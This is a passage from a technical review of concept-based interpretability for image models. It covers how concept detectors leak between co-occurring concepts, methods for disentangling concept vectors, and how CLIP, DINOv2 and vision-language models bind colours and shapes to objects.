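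The naming rule is enough to explain the result for the neurons. For the new detectors, the size limit, the sparsity loss and the naming rule all lower the count, so finding only one or two colours is weak evidence about how much colour information the layer contains. Training a supervised detector for each of the eleven colours on the same layer would show whether the information is there. The paper's supervised comparison does not test this, because it covered only names already given to unsupervised detectors, and with 512 detectors only one of those names was a colour.

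### Is one yes per patch enough?

In Broden, a patch with an object label also has a colour name, so it has at least two true labels. Yet with a coverage of 86 percent and a redundancy of 1.28, at most 42 percent of patches can have two or more positive answers. Low redundancy is good if the missing answers would have been wrong or would have repeated an earlier one, but for overlapping concepts they would have been correct.

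The supervised detectors are good evidence that the unsupervised ones miss many correct answers. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained one supervised detector for each concept name, using Interpretable Basis Decomposition. Though far fewer than the 512 unsupervised detectors, these produced 3.08 positive answers per patch, with slightly higher precision and three times the recall. The researchers suggest that their strict sparsity requirement may explain the unsupervised detectors' low recall.

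Some of the loss comes from splitting one concept among several detectors. In EDDP-C, 407 named detectors share 269 names, and detectors with the same name mostly respond to different patches. When the researchers combined detectors with the same name, counting a detection by any of them as a detection for that name, average recall rose from 0.20 to 0.35 and precision fell from 0.81 to 0.73. The splitting also keeps redundancy low.

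The thresholds account for more of it. When the thresholds were chosen using labels and the directions were left unchanged, recall reached 0.43 and precision fell to 0.60. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 0.29 to 0.49, about halfway to the supervised detectors' 0.68. Many of the directions therefore carry information about patches that their detectors classify as negative.

A better measure would count detections separately within each group of mutually exclusive concepts, so that detecting both car and red would not count as redundant. Grouping is easier here than during the search because the detectors already have names. Broden's categories could supply rough groups, although concepts within a category such as "object" can overlap.

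## Measured leakage between concepts that occur together, and attempts to remove it

Supervised detectors find more of the patches that show their concept, but they can do so by detecting something else that often appears with it. If most of the red things in the training pictures are cars, the red detector also learns to respond to cars, even ones that aren't red.

### A better prediction with less meaning

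Suppose a layer has one number for car and one for red. Each is the concept's true strength, with variance 1, plus independent noise of variance σ². If the two strengths have a correlation of ρ, the best linear predictor of red adds the car number to the red number with a relative weight of

ρσ² / (1 − ρ² + σ²).

For ρ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, the weight is 0.59, so the detector's direction is 30 degrees from the red axis. Without noise, the weight is zero because the red number alone gives the exact answer. The covariance formula for writing directions gives a tilted direction even without noise, by 39 degrees in this example.

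The table gives the squared correlation between each detector's score and the true strength of red:

| Detector for red | Pictures where car and red correlate at 0.8 | Pictures where they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| red number only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| red number + 0.59 × car number | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The tilted detector does better on pictures like those it was trained on and worse on others. It therefore scores higher on a test set with the usual mix of pictures, and the tilt can be detected only with pictures that show one concept without the other.

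### The TCAV score

Tilted vectors also distort explanations. Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors to measure whether a concept influences a class, using a score called TCAV (testing with CAVs). Let h(a) be the network's score for a class, computed from a layer's activations a, and let v be the CAV. The sensitivity of the class to the concept in one picture is the directional derivative

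S = ∇h(a) · v,

the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive. If a small step along "striped" raises the zebra score in 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Suppose the score for the class "car" rises with the car number and falls slightly with the red number, so its gradient is (1, −0.2) in every picture. The true red direction is (0, 1), which gives S = −0.2 and a TCAV score of 0. The tilted detector has the direction (0.51, 0.86), which gives S = 0.34 and a TCAV score of 1. The tilt turns a slight negative influence into the highest possible TCAV score. Because the TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, it doesn't reflect how weak the effect is.

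Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by training each CAV many times, typically 500, with different random negatives. They keep a result only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. This removes vectors that change from run to run, but a tilt in the vector's direction caused by the positive examples recurs in every run and passes the test.

The main validation of TCAV avoids the problem of concepts that occur together. The researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and TCAV scores closely matched how much each network relied on the picture or the caption. For the caption CAVs, however, they shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, so the example images didn't show the objects. The result provides little evidence about concepts that an analyst cannot separate in this way.

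### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement formally. The CAV v of one concept is entangled with a second concept if

a⁺ · v > a⁻ · v

for every activation a⁺ from a picture with the second concept and every a⁻ from a picture without it. In other words, the vector for red would also separate triangles from everything else without a single mistake. Ordinary CAVs rarely separate even their own examples that well, so in practice the researchers look at the cosines between CAVs.

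They built a synthetic dataset, Elements, whose pictures contain several small shapes with controlled colours, shapes and textures. They trained one model on each of three versions, which differ only in how red and triangle are related:

| Training pictures | Cosine between the red and triangle CAVs |
|---|---|
| all combinations equally common | no positive association |
| only triangles are red, but triangles also have other colours | slightly positive |
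| red and triangle always occur together | almost as high as between CAVs for the same concept |

In the last version, no training picture separates the two concepts, so it isn't clear that the model has two concepts to find.

The CAVs for mutually exclusive colours often had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the red CAV also means "not blue" and "not green", and that the model encodes these exclusions in its directions. The choice of pictures could produce the same pattern. If each picture has a fixed number of shapes, each red shape leaves one fewer that could be blue, so pictures chosen for red contain less blue than random pictures.

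The second version also produced a misleading TCAV score. One class was pictures with striped triangles of any colour. For the model trained on all combinations, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, but for the model that had seen only red triangles, "red" did too. That model recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to have used red. The result shows that the model doesn't need red, but red could still raise the class score. Testing the model on red striped squares, which it had never seen, would show whether it does.

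### Regular and irregular vessels

Nicolson and colleagues also examined a network they had trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Dermatologists look for features such as blood vessels, which can be regular, irregular or absent. The CAVs for such features classified only 50 to 65 percent of test pictures correctly (guessing would get 50 percent right) when the negatives were random pictures. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent when the negatives were pictures labelled "absent".

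The new negatives also often made CAVs with opposite meanings the most similar ones. For example, "regular vessels" had a cosine of 0.11 with "irregular vessels" and zero or less with every other concept. The pattern disappeared with random negatives. The researchers attribute it to the CAVs sharing negatives, which is also why the two hair colours were 60 degrees apart in an earlier example. They conclude that the vectors don't represent the concepts they are named after.

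That conclusion may be too strong. Regular and irregular vessels both differ from vessel-free skin in that vessels are visible, so their CAVs should be somewhat similar. A relative CAV, with irregular vessels as the negatives for regular ones, would isolate regularity. The CAVs' low accuracy is a better reason to distrust them. The TCAV scores were much the same for both kinds of negatives, and they agreed with medical expectations, since irregular features had high scores for malignant lesions. So plausible scores can come from vectors that barely detect their own concept.

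### Concepts the model never learned

An explanation can even assign importance to a concept that is absent from the model's training pictures. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without one artefact, an artificial microscope lens. They then inserted the lens into the pictures used to examine the classifier, more and more often on melanomas, until the correlation between lens and melanoma reached 0.94. The importance that a linear probe (a linear model that predicts the concept from the layer) assigned to the lens rose with the correlation, up to 12 percent of the total for 18 artefacts and diagnoses. Two CAV-based measures stayed high throughout.

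The paper's own method, ICON, measures how much of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. It attributed less than 1 percent of the variance in each of the last two layers to the lens. When two concepts explain the same variance, it is impossible to tell from the data which one is responsible, so ICON assigns the shared part to the stronger of the two. This convention reduces false alarms, but it could hide a weaker concept that the model does use.

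The difference affected the results for a network that estimates people's age from brain scans. Apart from age, the probe ranked employment status highest, presumably because retired people are older, while ICON gave it almost no importance. In an independent statistical test that held age and the other leading concepts fixed, the network's estimates depended significantly on three concepts, which were the three that ICON ranked highest after age and did not include employment status.

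### Birds without bills

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts and then chooses the class from those predictions alone. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, found that these concepts can leak, as CAVs can, even though they are part of the training. When they erased a bird's bill from a photograph, the model still confidently predicted concepts that describe the bill. It still predicted two of these concepts confidently after they erased the whole head.

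To measure this without editing pictures, they compared two kinds of test pictures for every pair of concepts. Dependent pictures contain both concepts or neither, and independent pictures contain only one. The more strongly two bird concepts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, were correlated, the less accurate the model was on independent pictures. For strongly negative correlations, the pattern reversed.

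They then generated pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes so they could set the correlation between a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces). Accuracy on uncorrelated test pictures stayed high for the torus, but for the icosphere it dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or a lower value with less training data. With a correlation of 1, the scores were 99.5 percent for the torus and 43.1 percent for the icosphere.

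The second number is worse than guessing, and close to what a torus detector would score if it were tested as an icosphere detector. Each picture contains two, three or four shapes. If these numbers are equally common and no shape appears twice, torus and icosphere are both present or both absent in 44 percent of pictures. The model had apparently learned to detect the torus, the easier shape, and used that for both concepts. In other pairs, both concepts lost accuracy. Cube and sphere, for example, scored 66.1 and 78.4 percent.

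Heidemann and colleagues also found lower accuracy for concepts outside the correlated pair. When cube and cone always occurred together, accuracy for the cylinder fell to 80.7 percent, although the cylinder was uncorrelated with both. Training a separate network for each concept raised it by 18 points. Accuracy for the correlated concepts themselves improved when training gave more weight to pictures that show only one of the two. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9 to 80.6 percent. This method needs some pictures that show one concept without the other, and it becomes less effective as such pictures become rarer.

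### Whitening a layer during training

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change the network itself. They replace a batch normalisation layer, which rescales each channel to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a layer that also removes the correlations between channels:

1. Subtract the mean from the activations and multiply them by a matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is their covariance matrix. The channels are then uncorrelated.
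2. Rotate the result, which keeps the channels uncorrelated. The rotation maximises the average value on axis j for example pictures of concept j.
3. Alternate between training the classifier and, every 20 batches, updating the rotation.

Chen and colleagues added such a layer to four scene classifiers and trained each for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, for example from 54.5 to 53.9 percent for ResNet-18. The average cosine between pictures of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. When they trained an ordinary network to recognise concepts as well as scenes, the cosine stayed around 0.74, so learning to recognise concepts doesn't by itself make them perpendicular.

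Overlapping concepts can still occur together after whitening. For example, a picture of a person in bed has high values on both the "person" and "bed" axes.

But whitening doesn't guarantee that each axis measures its own concept. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, and a picture of a blue bed ranked higher on it than on the "bed" axis. The rotation depends only on the average of each concept's examples, and most pictures of airplanes contain sky.

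Uncorrelated axes also cannot exactly match concepts that are truly correlated. The correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between them. If the correct answers for airplane and sky have a correlation of 0.5, they are 60 degrees apart, while the axes must be 90 degrees apart. The best compromise puts each axis 15 degrees from its concept, which gives a correlation of 0.97 with the correct answers. This falls to 0.89 when the concepts have a true correlation of 0.8, and to 0.71 for two exclusive concepts that split all pictures between them. Most exclusive objects appear in too few pictures for this to matter.

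Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strong for pairs such as airplane and sky. They suggest sorting concepts into general topics and allowing correlated axes within a topic but not between topics.

### Penalising similar vectors

Whitening requires retraining the network. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, leave the network alone and adjust only the CAVs. They begin with covariance-based estimates of the writing directions and minimise

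L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

L_CAV measures how well the vectors fit the activations. Each row of C is a CAV of length 1, so the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between CAVs. The second term sums the squared cosines between different concepts. An analyst can multiply the penalty for chosen pairs by a factor β, set above 1 for pairs that need more separation and below 1 for pairs that may stay similar.

They tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 labels such as "beard", "necktie" and "young". Within 300 passes, the vectors were nearly perpendicular. Average accuracy, measured by how often a picture with the concept scores above one without it, fell only slightly, but accuracy on some individual concepts changed more. "Pale skin" improved most and "young" lost most, while "black hair" hardly changed. When training started from random vectors, values of α between 0.0001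 and 1 gave both good accuracy and perpendicular directions. With much larger values, accuracy collapsed, because any set of perpendicular vectors satisfies the penalty, even a meaningless one.

The accuracy of this method depends on whether the true directions are perpendicular. In the earlier example where most cars are red, the writing directions for car and red are perpendicular, but the covariance formula's estimates are off by 37 degrees for car and 32 degrees for red, leaving them only 21 degrees apart. Turning both estimates outwards by equal amounts until they are perpendicular brings each within 3 degrees of its true direction. If the true directions were 53 degrees apart, however, at least one of the perpendicular vectors would be off by 18 degrees or more.

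Erogullari and colleagues then used the vectors to edit activations. In a model that generates faces, adding the ordinary "necktie" vector also produced moustaches and eyeglasses. The adjusted vector added a necktie with much less effect on the face. The evidence for this is a few example pictures.

They measured the removal of a concept more systematically. They put a timestamp on 40 percent of the pictures of blond people but on only 0.5 percent of the others, so the classifier learned to use it. They also put a white box on half of the pictures with a timestamp and on 10 percent of those without. Removing the timestamp with the ordinary vector improved accuracy only slightly on pictures with timestamps and reduced it sharply on clean pictures. With the adjusted vector, the classifier did well on both. Timestamps and boxes have little in common visually, so their true directions may well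 be close to perpendicular, which would favour the method.

Editing one concept can change others even when their vectors are perpendicular. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that in tests on language models, changing one feature often affected several concepts, even though the features hardly interacted. An analyst who wants to remove one concept therefore has to measure the effect on the others, whatever the cosines between their vectors.

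### Estimating each effect with the others held fixed

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, give two reasons why two concepts can have similar directions. The concepts may occur together in the examples, which biases the estimated directions, or they may actually overlap in the embeddings, which would remain true even if the estimates were perfect. Zhou and Gerych criticise concept whitening for ignoring co-occurrence, since its airplane axis can also capture sky.

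To correct for co-occurrence, they estimate all directions in one regression:

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n.

Here Z contains the embeddings of n pictures and Y their yes/no labels for all concepts, both with the averages subtracted. Row k of B is the change in the embedding associated with concept k when all other labels stay the same. For red, the regression in effect compares red cars with other cars, and other red things with things that are neither red nor cars. If red and triangle always occur together, as in one version of Elements, this kind of comparison is impossible. The term αI then divides their joint effect equally, so both concepts get the same direction.

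To reduce the real overlap, Zhou and Gerych train small networks, called adapters, on top of SigLIP 2, a vision-language model that they leave unchanged. One loss keeps pictures close to their captions, and another penalises squared cosines between the estimated directions. The adapters have 256 dimensions for 256 concepts, just enough for all directions to be perpendicular. A language model chose the concepts and labelled the pictures, so the labels contain some errors.

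The main test adds up the scores for ten attributes of a picture and checks whether that picture is among the top five of 278, which would happen by chance in 2 percent of cases. Overlap is the root mean square of the cosines between directions:

| Training of the adapters | Directions used in the test | Overlap | Picture in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| captions only | differences of averages | 0.171 | 57.2% |
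| captions only | joint regression | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| captions only | joint regression, then made perpendicular | 0 | 65.7% |
| penalty on differences of averages | differences of averages | 0.124 | 62.0% |
| penalty on joint regression (ConceptBasis) | joint regression | 0.057 | 72.8% |
| practice on the retrieval task | joint regression | 0.104 | 82.2% |

An overlap of 0.057 is slightly below the 0.0625 for random directions in 256 dimensions. Correcting for co-occurrence reduced overlap but hardly changed retrieval, so most of the improvement comes from reshaping the embeddings. Low overlap doesn't fully explain the improvement either, because exactly perpendicular directions did worse than ConceptBasis, and adapters trained on the task did best with almost twice the overlap of ConceptBasis. All the trained versions that Zhou and Gerych compared on ordinary matching of pictures and captions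 scored about 97 percent.

ConceptBasis detected single concepts less accurately. For 174 of the concepts, the chance that a picture with the concept scores above one without it was 0.868 with ConceptBasis, compared with 0.907 with differences of averages and caption training only. Zhou and Gerych expected this drop because differences of averages can use correlated concepts as evidence, as the tilted red detector does. That may be only part of the reason. The adapters trained on retrieval scored 0.900 with directions that also came from the joint regression, so the pressure towards perpendicular directions probably accounts for much of the drop.

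The test pictures show new kinds of objects, but many attributes, such as metallic and shiny, presumably still occur together in them. The comparison therefore favours detectors that rely on such correlations. Testing on pictures with only one of two correlated attributes, as Heidemann and colleagues did, would show whether the ConceptBasis detectors are worse at detecting the attributes themselves or score lower only because they rely less on correlations.

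### Beards, neckties and moustaches

Beards and neckties often occur together in CelebA because both are common in pictures of men. A necktie detector shouldn't respond to a bearded man without a necktie, so it is right to remove the similarity between the two detectors. Beards and moustaches also often occur together, but they look alike too, since both are facial hair.

Suppose the writing direction of beard is f + p and that of moustache is f + q, where f stands for facial hair and f, p and q are perpendicular and equally long. The two directions are 60 degrees apart. The nearest perpendicular pair replaces the beard direction with a multiple of 0.73f + p − 0.27q. Adding a beard along this new direction would also subtract some of q, the part that distinguishes a moustache, although many men have both.

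Concept directions can be similar but still distinct. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes vectors for 1,036 concepts in language models. In one model, the vectors for "warmth versus coldness" and "empathy versus indifference" had a cosine similarity of 0.943, an angle of about 19 degrees. Comparing vectors computed from separate halves of the examples showed how much each estimate varied by chance. For every concept, the distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times this variation.

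In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) go further and argue that concept vectors should reflect how concepts are related. In one of their tests, each handwritten digit always has its own colour, and a method passes if the vector for a digit is closest to the vector for its colour. CAVs passed for every digit. Nicolson and colleagues would call this result entanglement, as with the triangles that were always red.

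Raman and colleagues want to know these relations because, when an expert corrects one concept in a bottleneck model, the relations help to correct others. For example, a bird with a white body doesn't have a black one. But the vectors don't have to carry this information, since the representation that captured the relations best in the paper's tests was a list of the training pictures in which each concept occurs, which needs no network. An analyst could keep such a list alongside detectors that each measure a single concept. CAVs were also unreliable for this on bird photographs, where their nearest neighbours changed considerably between training runs.

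For exclusive concepts, a penalty on squared cosines pulls directions that are more than 90 degrees apart back to 90. This doesn't make the concepts harder to detect, but it can make editing harder. If "blond hair" and "black hair" are perpendicular, adding blond leaves the score for black unchanged, and the edited face has both. The analyst then has to remove black separately, as in the earlier edit that turned a building into an airplane.

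The topics that Chen and colleagues propose and the factor β of Erogullari and colleagues both allow exceptions for related concepts, but someone has to specify those exceptions. Zhou and Gerych automate part of this by merging words that apply to the same kinds of objects. They merged "fuzzy", "furry" and "hairy" into one concept because the penalty would otherwise have pushed apart three directions for the same property. "Soft" remained separate because their rule merges a group of words only if every pair in it is similar, and "soft" was similar to "fluffy" but not to "furry". Training therefore still pushes the direction for "soft" towards a right angle with the directions for concepts close to it in meaning.

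## Which object is red when an image holds several

Even if there were no leakage between detectors and the detectors for "car" and "red" never made a mistake, together they couldn't reliably detect red cars, because an image can show a car and something red without showing a red car. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the term "binding problem" for the task of working out which features belong to the same object.

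### Two pictures with the same contents

One picture shows a red car beside a white plane, and another shows a white car beside a red plane. Suppose that each object fills half of the patches and that every patch embedding is the sum of an object direction and a colour direction. The averages over all patches are then

½(car + red) + ½(plane + white) and ½(car + white) + ½(plane + red),

which are the same vector. No detector that works on this average can tell the pictures apart, however complex it is. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same example with a red apple and a green pear, calls it the "superposition catastrophe", and traces a simple form of the problem to Rosenblatt in 1961. Uselis and colleagues, whose theorem favours additive embeddings, acknowledge that a single list of concept values doesn't capture how attributes attach to objects.

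Intersecting the two masks patch by patch solves the problem here. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the intersection is the product of the car and red answers on each patch, and it matters whether one multiplies before or after averaging:

| | Average car answer × average red answer | Average of car × red on each patch |
|---|---|---|
| red car, white plane | ¼ | ½ |
| white car, red plane | ¼ | 0 |

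A combined "red car" unit, the kind that sparse autoencoders tend to learn, would also separate the pictures after averaging.

The two averages are equal only if the objects are the same size. If the car fills 60 percent of the patches and the plane 40 percent, the first picture's average contains 0.6 of red and the second's 0.4, so an analyst could use the amount of each colour to match it to an object. This stops working if a colour's strength also varies for other reasons, such as lighting.

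### When the masks mislead

The intersection of the masks can contain patches even if no car is red. Late-layer receptive fields are so large that a patch on the white car can carry some of the plane's red. If the two objects touch, a cell on the boundary contains both car and red, like the roofline cell with car and sky. Such cells are common, since an object that covers three by three cells has only one that isn't on its edge. A white car's bonnet can also reflect something red, which puts a red patch on a car that isn't red.

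The intersection of the "red" and "car" masks covers only part of a red car, because the tyres and windows are not red. A rule for "red car" therefore needs a threshold for how much of the car must be red, and applying it requires identifying which patches make up one car. If a red car stands in front of a white one, the car mask covers both and half of it is red, but a single car painted in two colours could produce the same masks.

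### Early tests with coloured shapes

CLIP turns an image into one vector and a caption into another, and scores the match by the cosine between them. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) tested CLIP on computer-generated cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. For pictures of a single object, CLIP picked the correct label from five options in 92 to 98 percent of cases.

Other pictures contained two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere. If "red cube" was the correct label, the wrong labels included "red sphere" and "yellow cube". CLIP's accuracy fell to 27 percent on one set of shapes and colours, 31 percent on another and 7 percent on a third, which had only two correct labels. Both the colour and the shape were wrong in only 1.5 percent of its errors. A model that recognised every colour and shape but guessed how they were paired would choose among about three labels and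 score around 33 percent. The first two results are roughly what one would expect from such a model.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the training combinations to 87 percent but lowered it to 0.25 percent on new ones. Most of the swapped labels in that test described combinations from the training set, so the model had probably learned to prefer familiar labels.

### Missing, or hard to read?

These tests compare images with text, so a failure could come from the image vector, the text vector or the match between them. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) examined the image vectors separately. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with swapped attributes in 50 to 58 percent of test cases, close to guessing. But linear probes trained on the image vectors alone to identify the colour of the cube, or the equivalent attribute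 of another object, were 95 to 99 percent accurate.

The paper compares probe accuracy with a chance level of 12 or 25 percent, which is too low a baseline. A probe that detected both colours in the picture and picked one at random for the cube would already score about 50 percent. A better control is an encoder the researchers trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on its image vectors reached only 66 percent. Accuracy on CLIP's vectors fell from about 90 percent with two objects to about 60 percent with many.

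Koishigarina and colleagues then left CLIP unchanged and multiplied its text vectors by one learned matrix, which they trained with swapped captions as negative examples. This raised the accuracy of choosing the right caption to between 94 and 97 percent. The image and text vectors therefore already contained much of the information about which object has which colour, but CLIP's training had not aligned it between them. The gain was smaller on photographs, where accuracy on one benchmark of swapped captions rose from 62 to 74 percent.

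This result is hard to reconcile with *Is CLIP ideal?* by Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), which proves that no space with one vector per image, one per text and cosine scores can represent both what images contain and which attributes belong to which object. They place a two-object image where it is as similar as possible to its own objects and as dissimilar as possible to all others. That point is the sum of the two single-object vectors, and in their derivation it stays the same when the objects swap attributes.

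However, Kang and colleagues only require correct matches to score higher than wrong ones, and many vectors that are not purely additive also meet this condition. For example, one could add a small component for each pairing, such as "red car", perpendicular to everything else. The correct matches would still score higher, and the two pictures would no longer have the same vector. The argument therefore rules out purely additive vectors but not single vectors in general. Their proposed remedy is still sensible. It compares every patch with every word and passes the resulting map of similarities to a small network, which keeps the location information that a single vector may lose.

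In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that CLIP does have such components for pairings. In computer-generated pictures of two animals, sums of one vector per object accounted for 84 percent of the variance in the image vectors, and sums of one vector per concept for 71 percent. Subtracting the concept vectors reduced probes' accuracy on individual concepts from 94 to 5 percent, but their accuracy on whole objects only from 96 to 85 percent. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both to almost nothing.

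These components don't seem to follow a simple rule. The researchers trained small networks to predict image vectors from a list of each object's concepts, then tested them on new combinations. The predicted vectors usually contained the right concepts, but they contained the right objects in at most 20 percent of cases. This is consistent with the high accuracy of the earlier probes. A classifier cannot return a colour that was missing from its training data, so the cube probe must have trained on cubes of every colour, and only the pairs of objects in the pictures were new.

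The failure isn't inevitable. The researchers trained similar models from scratch on symbolic scenes with 125,000 possible objects. These models recognised unseen objects almost perfectly once training covered 40 percent of the possible objects, but were below chance at 30 percent. Formulas that multiply concept vectors reproduced the models' embeddings well, while formulas that only add them failed to identify the objects.

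### How many bits of binding?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure binding in bits. Let O be the list of objects in a picture, F the list of features and Z the model's representation. The information that Z contains about the objects is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Subtracting I(F; Z), the information about features, leaves the information about how they are paired. If the two pictures of a car and a plane are equally likely, the features are the same in both, and the pairing is worth exactly 1 bit.

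Their test pictures were much more crowded, with 18 coloured shapes each, and the pairing was worth about 33 bits. They trained probes on DINOv2, reading either the single vector that summarises the image or all the patch vectors:

| Representation | Probe | Pairing information, bits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| summary vector | linear | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| summary vector | quadratic | 12.5 | 37.9% |
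| summary vector | deep network | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| all patch vectors | attention, then quadratic | 31.0 | 94.1% |

A quadratic probe can multiply entries of the vector with each other, and the attention probe first learns which patches to look at. The patches thus contain almost all the information about pairing, while the summary contains less than half. A linear detector on the summary finds almost none of it. Linear probes did much better in Koishigarina and colleagues' study, probably in part because most of their pictures contained two objects rather than 18, though the models and questions also differed. Huang and colleagues point out that a probe can find information that the model never uses.

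### Which patches belong together?

Knowing that a patch is red and on a car doesn't tell an analyst which car it belongs to. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether transformers represent which patches belong to the same object. Their probe decides whether two patches do by computing a score, xᵀWy + b, from their embeddings x and y. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6 percent of the time. The probe's accuracy was 90.2 percent on the large version of DINOv2 and 82.9 percent on CLIP, but only 76.3 percent on MAE, a model that learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures.

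In a picture of three red cars and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 separated the objects, while later layers increasingly represented all the red cars as one object. A late layer that works well for detecting "car" may therefore work poorly for telling one car from another.

*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the signal also weakens with distance. In DINOv3, a newer model in the same family, the probe gave two patches of a large object a 0.74 probability of belonging together if they were less than three patches apart, and 0.50 if they were more than 22 apart. It was also 12 to 13 percentage points less accurate at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, so a red car is harder to separate from a white car than from a white plane. Parts are less of a problem, because the probe grouped a part with its whole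 as readily as it grouped two patches of the whole.

### Thirty-six vectors for coloured shapes

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) links the geometry of concept vectors to mistakes about which property belongs to which object. It studies Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B, in which a vision encoder passes a sequence of image vectors to a language model. These are fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may make fewer such mistakes.

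Six colours and six shapes gave 36 combinations. For each one, the researchers generated 81 pictures of a single object in different positions, averaged the relevant image vectors, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1. They compared these vectors with two other sets. The first came from attention probes trained to detect each combination in crowded pictures. The second came from projecting the 36 probe vectors onto the ten main directions in which those vectors vary, because six colours and six shapes need only 5 + 5 dimensions if they combine by addition.

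The vectors for two objects were more similar when the objects shared a colour or a shape, and it made little difference which colour or shape it was. Savietto and colleagues conclude that the vectors factor into colour and shape. However, if each vector were exactly the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, "red square" plus "blue circle" would equal "red circle" plus "blue square", and adding up the object vectors would recreate the problem of the two pictures. The similarities don't show whether the sums are exact, because an extra component for each combination, perpendicular to all the others, would produce the same pattern with smaller cosines.

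The researchers then tested whether changing the vectors changes the model's answers. To turn object A into object B, they replaced every image vector h with

h − (h · v_A)v_A + (h · v_A)v_B,

where v_A and v_B are the vectors for the two combinations. Each picture contained A and a third object C but not B, and the three had no colour or shape in common. The model first had to answer correctly about this picture and about a version in which B really replaced A. An edit counted as successful if the model then reported B and C but no longer A:

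| Source of the vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention probes | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| attention probes, ten dimensions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| averages | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| probes on the mean of all patches | 53.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |

The attention probes detected their combinations with 98 to 99.9 percent accuracy on new pictures but were almost useless for editing, another example of the difference between directions that detect a concept and directions that change it. Probes on the mean of all patches were less accurate, at 73 to 89 percent, as expected if averaging loses some of the information about which color belongs to which shape. Even that accuracy may owe little to binding, because the absence of red is enough to rule out a red square.

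The test doesn't show that an edit affects only object A. The formula applies to every patch, and many pictures contained other objects with A's colour or shape. If all colour and shape vectors were perpendicular and equally long, an edit that turns red squares into blue triangles would also leave any red circle with equal amounts of red and blue. The researchers asked only about A, B and C, so they would not have noticed this change.

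In a separate test on 60 photographs, vectors for single colours computed from averages changed the reported colour in 85 to 96 percent of edits. Each photograph had one main object, so the model didn't have to match the colour to one of several objects.

To see whether the geometry predicts errors, the researchers showed the models pictures with 2 to 40 shapes and asked, for example, whether there was a purple heart. They measured the cosine between the vector for "purple heart" and that of the most similar other object. The higher the cosine, the less accurate the models were, with correlations of −0.90 to −0.97 when the heart was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. The models sometimes reported a purple heart when the picture contained only a purple star and a blue heart, for instance. People make similar mistakes, which psychologists call illusory conjunctions.

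These correlations are between averages over groups of trials, so they overstate how well the cosine predicts a single answer. The cosine also depends mainly on whether two objects share a colour or shape, so a count of shared features might predict the errors about as well. A second task gives better evidence that the cosine adds information beyond a simpler measure. The models had to pick the colour most similar to a target, and their confidence correlated more strongly with the cosines between colour vectors (0.78 to 0.84) than with distances between hues on a colour wheel (0.60 to 0.66). The two measures were about equally good at predicting which colour the models chose.

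### Images, patches and objects

The concepts "car, plane, red, white" describe both of the pictures at the start of this section. A list for each patch separates them, but it leaves other questions open:

| Pair of pictures | Concepts per image | Concepts per patch | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| red car and white plane, or white car and red plane | same | different | different |
| red car touching a white car, or one car in both colours | same | can be the same | different |

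To claim that a layer represents a red car, an analyst has to group the patches into objects and check the colour within each group. A same-object probe could supply the groups, although it would be least reliable for large cars and for cars next to other cars. To claim that the network also uses the red car, the analyst has to intervene. They could change the colour only on that car's patches, leave other red things unchanged, and see whether the prediction changes.
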